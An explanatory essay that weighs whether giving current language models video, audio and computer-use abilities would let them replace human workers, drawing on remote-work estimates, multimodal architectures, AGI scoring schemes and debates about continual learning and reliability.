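# Could Current Language Models Replace Human Workers if They Had Video, Audio and Other Senses?

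## What the question asks, and how a language model is given new senses

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous body of writing to predict the next piece of text. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on such models. People disagree about how close the models are to doing the work of human employees, and about what stands in the way. Some think the main obstacle is that developers built the models for text, whereas an office worker also watches a screen, talks on the phone, sits in meetings and moves a mouse. They expect that giving the models those inputs and outputs would remove most of the difference between them and human workers.

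The extension claim is that current language models could replace human workers if developers gave them more modalities. A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images, video, sound, touch, mouse clicks or the commands that move a robot. A multimodal language model takes in or produces at least one modality besides text. Leading models already take images, and many take sound or video, so researchers can test much of the claim now.

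"Replace human workers" can mean several things. A job consists of many tasks, and a model can take over one of them, such as drafting a firm's routine letters, without eliminating anyone's job. Some jobs consist entirely of remote work, meaning work that a person can do through a computer and an internet connection. Roofing is not remote work, and video input would not enable a model to carry tiles up a ladder. Helping a worker also differs from fully replacing one, which means that the employer gets the work done without that person. If a model helps an accountant finish in one day what used to take her two, her employer may hire fewer accountants next year. But the model has not done an accountant's job, because she still chose what to hand over and caught the mistakes.

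The claim also has three versions. In the strong version, adding modalities would be enough for a model to replace an employee. In the moderate version, it would close most of the gap between them. In the weak version, more modalities are necessary but not sufficient, so a model could have every sense a job requires and still fail at it. The weak version contradicts the strong one, but in casual argument "it needs to see the screen" can mean either. Trying a model on a job for which it already has the necessary senses would test which of the two is right.

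### How much work runs through a computer

A model could in principle do remote work without a body, so the amount of remote work roughly indicates how much work is at stake. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, University of Chicago economists Dingel and Neiman (2020) estimated how much of the American economy could carry on during the pandemic. They counted whole jobs, using survey answers from O*NET, an occupational database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. They excluded every occupation whose answers ruled out working from home, for instance because people in it work outdoors every day. The remaining occupations made up 37% of US jobs and 46% of wages. They called this an upper bound because they ignored many features that make working from home difficult but not impossible. For example, their method counts 98% of teachers as able to work from home, and reclassifying them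 would take about six percentage points off the total. When they judged the occupations by hand instead, they got 32% of jobs.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, counted how many tasks can be done remotely. Its analyst had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, label each task in O*NET as remote or in-person based on its description, then checked a small random sample of the labels. GPT-4o labelled about 34% of tasks as remote. These tasks are spread across occupations, so only about 13% of occupations have all five of their most important tasks labelled remote, and only 18% have their top three labelled remote. The analyst guesses that Dingel and Neiman's figure is so much higher because the pandemic changed people's standards, so that a doctor's appointment by video, for example, counted as good enough in 2020.

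For replacing whole workers, 13% is probably a better guide than 34%, but it is still a rough figure. It is a share of occupations, not workers, and it depends on labels from a single model that is now old. Employers can also regroup tasks, giving one person the in-person work left over from five jobs.

Epoch AI went on to ask how much the economy would grow if machines did all remote work. Its model treats output *Y* as a mix of remote labour *R* and in-person labour *N*:

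$$Y = A\,[\alpha R^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)N^{\rho}]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Here α is the weight of remote labour, *A* is overall productivity, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one kind of labour can replace the other. The analyst multiplied *R* by 100 to 1,000 and assumed that about half of the displaced remote workers would move to in-person work. The economy doubles when σ is 0.5 and grows more than tenfold when σ is 10. Growth is limited when σ = 0.5 because the exponent ρ is then −1, so *Y* only approaches *AN*/(1 − α) as *R* grows without limit. In-person work then constrains output, and further digital workers add almost nothing.

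The analyst thinks the tenfold outcome is more likely, partly because US output fell by only about 9% in early 2020 while roughly a third of workers switched to working from home. This is one episode, and the analyst concedes that it can be interpreted in other ways. Both outcomes also depend on machines being able to do all remote work, which is in dispute.

### From pixels and sound to tokens

Before a language model processes text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and swaps each token for a vector, a long list of numbers. The transformer, the type of network behind almost all language models, relates the vectors to one another and computes which token is likely to come next. The vectors don't have to come from text. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained in early 2024 that once a special-purpose tokenizer has processed an image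 or a recording, the result can go into the same underlying architecture.

To prepare an image for a language model, software typically first cuts it into small squares called patches. A picture 224 pixels on a side, cut into 16-pixel squares, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. With three colour values per pixel, each patch is a list of 768 numbers. A trained network called an encoder turns the patches into vectors that carry information about what the picture contains. An adapter, usually a much smaller network, then converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for its own tokens. The converted vectors are placed in the same sequence as the words of the user's question, and the model continues the text as it would after any other input. Video adds more frames and often a soundtrack.

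Sound can take a similar route. A common method first converts the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of which pitches are present at each moment, and passes that through an encoder. Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, does without both. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the software cuts the raw recording, which has 16,000 readings per second, into frames of 640 readings, or 40 milliseconds. Each frame becomes one token by a calculation that is, in outline,

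$$e = W\,\frac{x}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}$$

where *x* is the list of 640 readings, rms(*x*) is their root mean square (dividing by it brings loud and quiet frames to a common scale), and *W* is a table of numbers that the model learned in training. The result *e* is the vector that enters the language model.

At 25 tokens a second, an hour of sound takes 90,000 tokens, and an eight-hour working day takes 720,000. The context window, the number of tokens a model can take into account at once, goes up to 256,000 in this family of models, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the model card of a sibling model. Less than three hours of sound would fill a window of that size, even without any text or pictures.

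Images involve the same trade-off. A setting in Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* caps the number of tokens that the model spends on each image or video frame. A higher cap helps the model read small print but makes it slower and uses more tokens. In September 2026 Google introduced a method that partly avoids this problem for long recordings. Instead of taking in the whole video, the model requests a transcript, particular frames or a stretch of the audio track as it needs them, which by Google's count uses up to 88% fewer tokens. The drawback is that the model has to guess which parts to request.

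### Joining the new sense to the model

In a 2023 Scientific American article, *The Latest AI Chatbots Can Handle Text, Images and Sound. Here’s How*, Douwe Kiela, who teaches machine learning at Stanford, described two ways to connect all this to a language model. The simpler way is to stack separate models, so that one writes a caption for the picture and the chatbot receives only the caption. In the other, engineers insert part of an image model into the language model and retrain the result on pictures, captions and text until it links them reliably.

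Kiela suspected that Google had stacked Bard, its chatbot at the time, and that OpenAI might have grafted GPT-4. When the magazine gave both a photograph of a restaurant receipt and asked them to split the bill, ChatGPT got it right and Bard misread a 9 as a 0. Stacking may not have caused the error, since the two systems differed in many other ways, but the example shows a weakness of the method. If the caption is wrong or leaves something out, the language model can't check it against the picture.

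Developers can also train a single model on several modalities from the start. Google describes its Gemini models as "multimodal from the ground up". Taken literally, the extension claim is about adding senses to today's language models. A model that learned from images and sound throughout its training is a different model. If it turned out to be a better worker, the reason might be what it learned from the extra data rather than the extra input it receives while working.

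### Outputs, and why text goes a long way

Outputs are in one respect easier than inputs, because text can serve as a command. A model writes something like "click at this point on the screen", ordinary software carries out the click, and a new screenshot goes back into the model. Operating software through screenshots, mouse and keyboard is known as computer use. A model that repeatedly acts through tools and takes in the results is called an agent. CSET's explainer already mentioned open-source tools that turned a model's text into clicks and keystrokes, and a Google system, PaLM-E, that turned plain English instructions into commands for robots. Text can specify a click almost completely, since a click is only a position and a button, but a robot's grip is harder to put into words because so much depends on force and timing.

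The choice of design matters most for speech. In a chain, one model transcribes what the caller says, a language model writes a reply, and a third model reads it aloud. The alternative is a single model that takes in and produces sound.

The chain loses whatever the transcript leaves out. "It's fine" looks the same on the page whether the speaker is content or close to tears. Google's current transcription model, Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, marks who is speaking and when each word is spoken, which keeps some of the timing, but pitch, volume and hesitation are mostly lost. The stages also have to wait for one another, and the software must decide when the caller has finished, so it can mistake a pause for the end of a sentence. The language model has finished its work by the time the third model reads the reply aloud, so if the caller interrupts, other software has to stop the playback and work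 out how much of the reply the caller heard. A single model that receives sound while it produces sound can, at least in principle, change its reply in the middle of a word.

Companies still use chains, though. In September 2026 Google released Gemini 3.8 Live, which works directly from audio to audio, and one week later it released a cheap text-to-speech model that it recommends for voice "cascades", the industry's name for chains. A chain lets a company choose the language model in the middle. Google also offers Gemini 3.8 Live in two forms, one that replies without pausing to reason and another that reasons in the background while the conversation continues, so there is still a trade-off between quick replies and careful ones even in a single model.

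### What leading models take in and produce

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for its most capable model as of September 2026, lists text as input and output, images as input only, and audio and video as "Not supported". The model does support computer use, taking in screenshots as images and giving commands such as clicks as text. Astra can therefore operate a spreadsheet, but it can take a phone call only if other software converts the caller's speech to text and Astra's replies to speech.

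Google spreads the modalities over several products. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the general release of the company's newest frontier model on 10 November. Google Cloud's *Google models*, a late-November catalogue, recommends Carbon for long, complex work in fields such as coding, finance and law, and has separate entries for live voice, speech output, video generation and robotics. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* lists prices for text, image, video and audio input to the low-cost Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so this model accepts all four, though audio costs twice as much as the others. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* describes a model that produces video but does not handle audio.

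| Model | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | text, images | text, including commands for computer use |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | text, images, video, sound | text |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | sound | sound, and calls to other software |
| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | text, images, video | text, video |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | text, images, video, sound | text, and calls that trigger robot actions |

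The inputs do not include touch, smell or force. A wide range of senses also doesn't indicate a model's general ability. Astra takes fewer kinds of input than Google's budget model, yet it was close to the top of a composite index of AI benchmarks in November, with 57 points to Carbon's 59, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*. Broad inputs are not new, either. Google's *Gemini models* already listed audio, images, video and text as inputs for Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-2025. If models lacked only senses, some of the effect should have shown up since then.

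### One job, part by part

A property manager who looks after forty rented flats spends much of the day on text, such as tenants' emails, leases and reminders about late rent. The rent ledger is in an accounting program designed for a person with a mouse, so working on it requires screenshots as input and clicks as output. One tenant sends a photograph of a brown stain on the ceiling. Another sends a shaky video of a washing machine making a grinding noise, where the sound probably matters more than the picture. Together, the listed inputs and outputs of current models cover all of this, but no single model in the table does.

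Then a frightened caller phones to report water coming through a light fitting, and talks over every question. The manager needs to hear and speak with little delay, because the instruction to "switch off the power at the fuse box" has to come while the caller is still talking. A chain can do this, but does it badly if it waits for silence before speaking.

Other parts of the job need a body. A manager on a visit smells gas or damp, feels a floorboard give, and notices that a lock takes too much force to turn. Somebody has to close the stopcock and hand over the keys. Human managers who live in another city send a plumber or ask the tenant to hold up a phone, and a model could presumably do the same. Dingel and Neiman's method classifies 87% of management jobs as doable from home, which seems generous for this job unless such delegation counts.

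Other parts of the manager's job don't require any sense the model lacks. The manager remembers that this plumber overcharged last winter, knows which tenants keep their promises to pay, decides whether to allow another two weeks, and answers to the owner if a deposit disappears. Even a new employee with perfect eyesight and hearing cannot do most of this on the first day, and learns it over some months. Under the strong version of the extension claim, a model with the right inputs and outputs could also do this part of the job, while under the weak version it would fail here.

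## The case that missing senses and outputs are the main gap

A language model can already do much of the property manager's desk work, such as drafting letters, reading leases and working out what a tenant owes. People who hold the extension claim generalise from cases like this. They argue that models already match educated people at a great deal of reasoning when the problem is given as text, but that jobs also require people to see, hear, speak and operate tools. They add that the training methods that worked for text work on any data that software can turn into tokens. They conclude that once the right data is collected and the engineering is done, models should be able to handle the phone calls and video inspections too.

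### How well the premises hold up

The best language models perform at gold-medal level in the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics, according to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that models beat human baselines on PhD-level science questions but still failed to read analogue clocks, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns*. The extension claim predicts this pattern, since science questions usually arrive in words and a clock face has to be seen.

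A better test gives a model the same problem in two forms. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test, a person picks the missing shape that completes a pattern in a grid. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models score 15 to 40 points higher when they get a written description of the puzzle instead of the picture, which puts them above most people. They conclude that the models can do the reasoning but have trouble perceiving the picture. That is plausible, but whoever writes the description chooses which features to mention, and part of what the test measures is the ability to notice that, for example, shading matters and size doesn't. They also cite an engineer who enlarged some logic puzzles without changing the logic and saw the models' results drop sharply. But a larger puzzle is also a longer input, so trouble with perception may not fully explain the drop.

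The models in these tests could already take images as input but lacked skill in using them. Anyone who defends the extension claim today therefore has to mean that models should see and hear about as well as they read, which requires much more than connecting a camera.

Hardly anyone disputes that jobs require seeing, hearing and operating tools. The argument also assumes that one training method works for every kind of data. The best-known demonstration of this is DeepMind's 2022 paper *A Generalist Agent*, which describes a system called Gato. Gato was a single transformer with about 1.2 billion parameters, small even for 2022, and DeepMind trained it on 604 tasks. It could chat, caption pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. The software sorted each continuous quantity, such as the force at a robot's joint, into one of 1,024 numbered bins, so the network could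 learn to predict movements as tokens, just as it predicted text. On more than 450 of the tasks, Gato reached at least half of an expert's score.

Half of an expert's score is too low to keep a job, but the important result was that one network could learn such different tasks at all. Gato learned its control tasks mostly by imitating recordings of specialist programs that had already mastered them, so it supports the premise about tokens only for work that has been recorded well. Few employers have recordings of, for example, how a property manager calms a frightened tenant.

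Khoja and Hiscott give the fullest defence of the last step, the claim that the rest is data and engineering. They sort future advances into "business-as-usual" engineering, standard breakthroughs (about the size of the first reasoning models of 2024, which work through a problem at length before they answer) and paradigm shifts, such as the transformer. They expect business as usual to be enough for vision and hearing. On part of a spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. They suspect that hearing lags mainly because the large companies have given it low priority, since a start-up, Sesame AI, had built better voice models than theirs. Their case is weaker for intuitive physics. The best models at the time barely beat chance at judging whether a video showed something physically possible, and Khoja and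 Hiscott say little more than that they expect general progress to help.

The argument also assumes that nothing else is missing, though its proponents seldom say so. A model could be good at "much text-based reasoning" and still lack something other than senses that a job requires. One example is the manager's memory of which plumber overcharged last winter, which is neither a sense nor reasoning. If models can't acquire such memories, every stated premise could be true and the conclusion would still be false. The conclusion depends mostly on this unstated premise and the one about engineering. The premise about tokens supports it less than it seems to, because it shows only that a network can take in a kind of data.

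### Who has held which version

None of the well-known statements usually associated with this claim makes the strong version of it. Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind and one of Gato's creators, came close in tone. In May 2022 he responded on Twitter to an opinion article that was sceptical about Gato, writing "The Game is Over!" and saying that progress was now all about scale. But his list of what still had to be done included smarter memory, greater efficiency and safety as well as more modalities. He thought that solving these problems would deliver artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as a person across the board. He was boldly claiming that only engineering remained, but he counted the missing senses as one of several problems.

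In his 2023 essay *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches statistics at Berkeley, expected developers to train models on unusual kinds of data such as molecular structures, network traffic and brain scans. He thought the models might develop intuitions that people lack, which would take them beyond human workers in those areas. He did not argue that missing senses kept models out of ordinary jobs.

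A year later Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, popularised the phrase "drop-in remote worker" in *Situational Awareness*. He meant an AI that a firm could take on like a new colleague for almost any job done from a computer. He thought chatbots needed three things to become one: enough context to learn about the firm and the task, more time to think before answering, and full use of a computer. Only the last involves modalities, so he held the weak version for screen and mouse. He didn't list hearing or video among the obstacles. Within months, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which supplied some of the thinking time.

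Khoja and Hiscott are closer to the moderate version. Most of the shortcomings they discuss involve perception in some way, and they expect ordinary engineering to fix all of them except continual learning, the ability to keep gaining lasting knowledge and skills after training ends, which they think needs a standard breakthrough. On a strict reading, theirs is the weak version, since better senses alone would not complete the model. They are also writing about AGI, not employment.

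A claim related to the extension claim is that models already have the raw intelligence and lack only scaffolding, the software that turns a model into an agent. Todd rejects this in *Do we already have AGI?*, a post from 2026. Some of the gaps look to him like gaps in raw skill, and if nobody has yet built the right scaffolding, he argues, building it is a large part of the problem. The same reply applies to the claim that a model "only needs to see the screen", because adding that ability can take years of work.

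Optimists in late 2026 say less about senses. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested people may look back on GPT-6 Astra as the model that marked the arrival of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by autonomy and by performance at "most economically valuable work". Astra takes neither sound nor video, so if Brockman is right, the lack of those inputs was not the main obstacle to AGI.

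### Counting the gap

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to quantify the claim. It defines AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking, and scores models on ten broad abilities worth 10% each. These abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' standard classification of human mental abilities, which is based on a century of statistical work on how people's test results correlate. The paper divides each broad ability into narrower ones, with example tasks that anyone can try on a model and mark by hand. A score of 100% would signify AGI.

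GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. The last column of the table shows GPT-5's total if it got full marks for vision, hearing and every part of working memory, and its other scores stayed the same.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with perfect perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 10 |
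| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **73** |

Working memory, the ability to hold something in mind and manipulate it, is included in this calculation because GPT-5 lost points there only on perceptual material. It scored two out of two for text, zero out of two for sound, one out of four for images and video, and one out of two for combining modalities. Filling those gaps would add six points. Full marks for vision would add another six and full marks for hearing another four, raising the total from 57% to 73%. Long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience, would stay at zero.

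By this count, perfect perception closes 16 of the 43 missing points, or 37% of the gap. A defender could fairly attribute more of the gap to the senses. Seven points are missing for speed, mostly on tests that involve looking, listening or moving a pointer. Khoja and Hiscott attribute most of the three lost reasoning points to poor vision. One point is missing for culture, where a test may involve identifying someone in a picture, and two for fluency, which includes naming objects and sketching. If better perception recovered all of these points, GPT-5 would reach 86%, and the senses would account for two thirds of the gap. The remaining 14 points are ten for storage and four for hallucination, which means stating invented facts as if they were true. The moderate version therefore holds only on the more generous count, and the strong version fails on both.

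Khoja and Hiscott list image support, audio support, a much larger context window and mathematical skill as GPT-5's main improvements over GPT-4. The component scores support what they say about images and audio. Of the 30 points gained, six came from hearing, four from vision and two from working memory for images and mixed material, together 40% of the improvement. The largest single rise, seven points, was in on-the-spot reasoning, which they do not list.

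Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 a zero for vision and write that it could not perceive images at all, yet in 2023 ChatGPT split a restaurant bill from a photograph. They presumably scored the original text-only release. If so, some of the visual gain came within the GPT-4 generation, when OpenAI added image input. This modestly supports the extension claim, because a new sense added to what an existing model could do.

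These figures are a year old, and newer scores on the same scale are scarce. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the paper still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. That September, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5's component scores as its benchmark for machine ability. Todd expects that GPT-5.4, running in software that lets it act as an agent, would score above 57%, with particular gains in memory, but he highly doubts that it would reach 100%.

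Astra would surely do better than GPT-5 on reasoning. One ability GPT-5 lacked was working out an unstated rule from feedback. ARC-AGI-3 tests a similar ability by putting a model in an unfamiliar game without instructions. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 62.7% on it under standard conditions and 99.9% when it could keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. Astra made that gain without any new sense. However, Astra by itself would probably score below GPT-5 on hearing, because it takes no audio.

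### Objections to the sum

Adding up points makes sense only if the list is fair. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues in the score's favour that psychologists fixed its structure beforehand, so a system cannot pass by excelling at a convenient subset. It treats the weights as a later choice, made for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to reward breadth and that other weights could be reasonable.

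The weights do not reflect what employers need. GPT-5 lost four points on hearing, including one for keeping a rhythm and one for judging music. A property manager can work without either skill, but those two points equal half of the points available for avoiding hallucination.

A deeper objection is that addition lets strengths make up for a zero. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that abilities depend on one another, so that a complete failure in one should drag down the whole. He replaces the ordinary average of the ten scores *s* with a generalised mean,

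$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

in which the exponent *p* sets how far a strong score can compensate for a weak one. At *p* = 1 this is the usual average. As *p* falls, low scores weigh more, and at *p* = −1 a single score near zero pulls the result almost to zero. Fourati averages *M* over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, with a tiny positive number in place of any zero. GPT-4 then gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. (He worked from a figure of 58% for GPT-5's ordinary score, one point above the current version of the paper.)

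Fourati's formula supports the extension claim much less than simple addition does. Full marks for vision, hearing and working memory would raise GPT-5 only from 24% to about 30%. If perception stayed the same and memory storage rose from 0% to 30%, a case Fourati tries himself, the score would be about 55%. But raising storage from 0% to just 1% would take GPT-5 to about 36%, more than it would gain from full marks in the other three areas. It seems unlikely that so small an improvement in memory is worth more to an employer than excellent vision and hearing, or that a hand-marked test could reliably distinguish 1% from 0%. Fourati is right that a zero matters, but his formula doesn't reliably show how much.

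In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) argues for weighting each ability by how central it is to intelligence. He argues that a slow system can still learn, but one that retains nothing can't build on experience. Yet his example weights give memory storage only 7%, less than it had before. GPT-5 would score about 64% with these weights, and 79% if it also had perfect perception, so they favor a model with the defect he criticizes. This is probably because he relies largely on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people. Nearly everyone who takes such tests has a working long-term memory, so the correlations are weak evidence about a mind that has none. Reynolds calls the weights illustrative and concedes that they rest on correlations.

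He also objects to testing a system only once. A model may follow a tenant's preferences perfectly while they are in its context window but no longer have access to them in a new session. A single test would record only the first result.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that a system with a total score of 90% but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total. They also say that their score does not directly predict automation. For that, they define a separate concept, "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

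The extension claim covers touch and motor commands as well as sight and sound, but the ten abilities leave out touch and movement, which physical tasks require. Hendrycks and colleagues omitted them deliberately, to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. The theory they used does include such abilities, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which draws five domains from it, includes one for sensory and motor skill. If touch and movement were an eleventh ability with equal weight and GPT-5 scored zero on it, its total would fall from 57% to 52%, and the total with perfect sight and hearing would fall from 73% to 66%. The omission hardly matters for a bookkeeper who works from home, but a roofer's job depends on the abilities that the score leaves out.

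## The case that more senses would not be enough

GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, and perfect sight and hearing would not have changed that. Some people who doubt that more senses would be enough think models are kept out of jobs mainly by this inability to learn, together with poor judgement and unreliability. Others think a model trained mainly to predict text is the wrong thing to add senses to, however good the senses are. Someone who worries mostly about learning can still think text prediction is an excellent starting point.

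### A worker who never improves

In a June 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel described spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce the show. He asked them to tidy automatic transcripts, pick out clips worth posting and write essays with him a passage at a time. These tasks involve only text, so a lack of sight and hearing should hardly matter. He rated the models 5 out of 10, and he still hires a person for the transcripts because a person gets better at the job.

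He compares the problem to teaching the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, hearing the result and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each pupil away at the first mistake and gives notes on what went wrong to a new pupil who has never touched a saxophone. No pupil would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. Users teach a language model in much the same way, because every session starts with the same model and they can change only its instructions.

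Patel grants that models learn within a session. After he has rewritten several bad paragraphs himself, the model's suggestions for the next one improve, but only until the session ends. Software can carry forward a summary of a long session, but the summary leaves things out. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary omitted the reason for the change.

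Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years and led Tesla's self-driving team from 2017 to 2022, gave a similar diagnosis that October in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still a decade away*. He said that people build up something like a context window during the day, and that during sleep the brain turns part of it into lasting changes. Language models have no such stage, so their weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same. When Patel asked what keeps agents from working like employees or interns, Karpathy listed too little intelligence, too few modalities, poor computer use and no continual learning. He therefore supports the weak version of the extension claim. He guessed that fixing everything on the list would take about a decade.

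Patel doesn't dismiss modalities either. He thought computer use was at an early stage in 2025 and gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts. He also gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. If AI progress stopped, he expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher defending the premise that the rest is data and engineering, had told him that companies would automate such work within five years even then, because data on each task is easy enough to collect.

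### Judgement in small things

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel answers that premise with the example of a biologist whose work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher said that image classification is a textbook problem and that a model could easily learn the task. Patel agrees, but he argues that the model would learn what macrophages look like on slides prepared in this lab, and the next small task would need another round of data collection and training. The biologist learns such things from a colleague's remark or her own mistakes. Patel estimates that a worker makes about a hundred such judgements a day, and that they change from one day to the next.

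The story is awkward for the extension claim because the task is visual, yet a model with excellent eyesight would still have to learn what counts as a macrophage in that lab. Karpathy makes the same point about radiology. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, once predicted that the job would disappear, and computer vision did become very good at reading scans. But Karpathy says the number of radiologists is growing, because they also deal with patients and do a lot of other messy work. He expects call centres to change sooner, with AI taking perhaps 80% of the volume while people handle the rest and supervise. Call-centre work is repetitive and all digital, but it also depends on hearing and speaking, so the extension claim fits it better than most jobs.

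Karpathy and Patel disagreed about why models do so much better at programming than at other office work. Karpathy argued that code is text, and that programmers already have software that shows exactly what changed between two versions of a file, while nobody has built the equivalent for presentation slides. If he is right, slides should become easier once models handle layout and pictures well, which favours the extension claim. Patel replied that models also disappoint at many text-only tasks. His friend Andy Matuschak had tried to get a model to write good flashcards using examples, extra training and document search, but none of the results satisfied him. Karpathy admitted that he had no very good answer, except that code is more structured than prose.

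Karpathy's own experience also counts against the idea that text is enough. While writing nanochat, a small, complete recipe for a ChatGPT-like system, he used his own method to synchronize eight processors. The coding models kept trying to restore the standard method. They had all the information they needed as text but still could not recognize that this program was unusual. By 2026 he sounded more hopeful. He said that when an agent failed, it often felt as though it had the ability but he had given it poor instructions or a poor memory tool.

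### Ninety per cent is one nine

Karpathy's views on reliability come from self-driving cars. Carnegie Mellon University had a self-driving truck in 1986, and a Waymo car gave him a perfect drive around Palo Alto around 2014, yet he considers the problem far from finished. A system that works 90% of the time has one "nine" of reliability, one that works 99% of the time has two, and he says each additional nine takes about the same amount of work. His team at Tesla added two or three nines in five years.

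The later nines matter because most work comes in chains. If a task has *n* steps, and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, then it completes the whole task with probability

$$P = p^{\,n}$$

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of completing a 20-step task without a mistake. That chance rises to 82% if it gets each step right 99% of the time, and to 98% at 99.9%. These figures assume that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them, so a model that checks its own work will do better. Better vision reduces mistakes that come from misreading the screen, but it doesn't stop a model from paying an invoice twice after reading it correctly.

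Patel challenged Karpathy on this comparison. He said that much of the long wait for self-driving cars was spent on basic perception, which newer models have from the start, so office agents might need far less time. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of that ability newer models start with. If Patel is right, perception was a large part of the problem in at least one job, driving, and engineers largely solved it.

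### How much depends on learning

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that continual learning is a major bottleneck, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI magazine Transformer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been more optimistic. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected more specifically in a comment on Patel's June essay. He thinks that people learn on the job mainly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever led to a good result, works in a broadly similar way. Models are worse at judging their own work and need many more examples, but he regards both as differences of degree. He also thinks that agents usually fail for other reasons before poor learning becomes the problem. On software tasks that take a person three hours, agents mostly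 got confused or planned badly, and better learning would not have prevented those failures.

Another reply is that the context window could serve as memory. Patel considers this argument against his own view in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026). Employers often say that new staff take six months to become useful, so a model whose window held six months of work might not need to change its weights. He doubts this because the stored material grows with every token, whereas people compress what they learn, which helps them apply it to new cases. A reader who favours the long-window approach had already conceded in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a software engineer's whole career would take about a million times more tokens than a one-million-token window holds, and that models soon stop benefiting from extra examples.

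Patel also argues in his June 2026 essay that practice is hard to supply. Developers can set a thousand copies of a coding agent to work on identical copies of a program and reinforce whatever succeeds, but Amazon would block a thousand bots sent through its checkout. He concedes that developers may soon get around this by training computer-use agents on copies of popular websites. But nobody can replay a court case or the founding of a company a thousand times, and a video feed of the courtroom would not change that.

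His forecast has since changed a lot. In December 2025 he found it "super implausible" that an automated AI researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build AGI. By November 2026 he expected something close to that. He now argues that progress in AI research is easy to score, so models could become very good at research first and then speed up everything else. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* quotes him predicting that AIs will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

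In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, though, Patel (2026) maintains that missing learning abilities still hold models back at work, and says GPT-6 "can't be my video editor". The video editor is a poor example of this, and his transcripts are a better one, because without video or sound input, GPT-6 Astra would fail at video editing even if it learned as well as a person.

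### The colleague in the chat window

Suppose a letting agency hires an experienced property manager, Ruth, who works only through a chat window, reading what her colleagues type or paste and typing back. She can do the desk work, but somebody else has to take the phone calls and look at tenants' photographs. The agency loses part of what she could do in person, but it still has good reason to keep her.

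Suppose the agency also opens a chat window with a language model, so that Ruth and the model have the same inputs and outputs. If missing senses were the main difference between models and employees, the two should be about equally useful over chat. If Ruth is much more useful, something else must explain it. Perhaps she remembers in November what someone typed in March, or asks before sending an eviction notice. Patel's transcripts come close to a real test of this, but an imperfect one, because a human who tidies a transcript can also play the recording.

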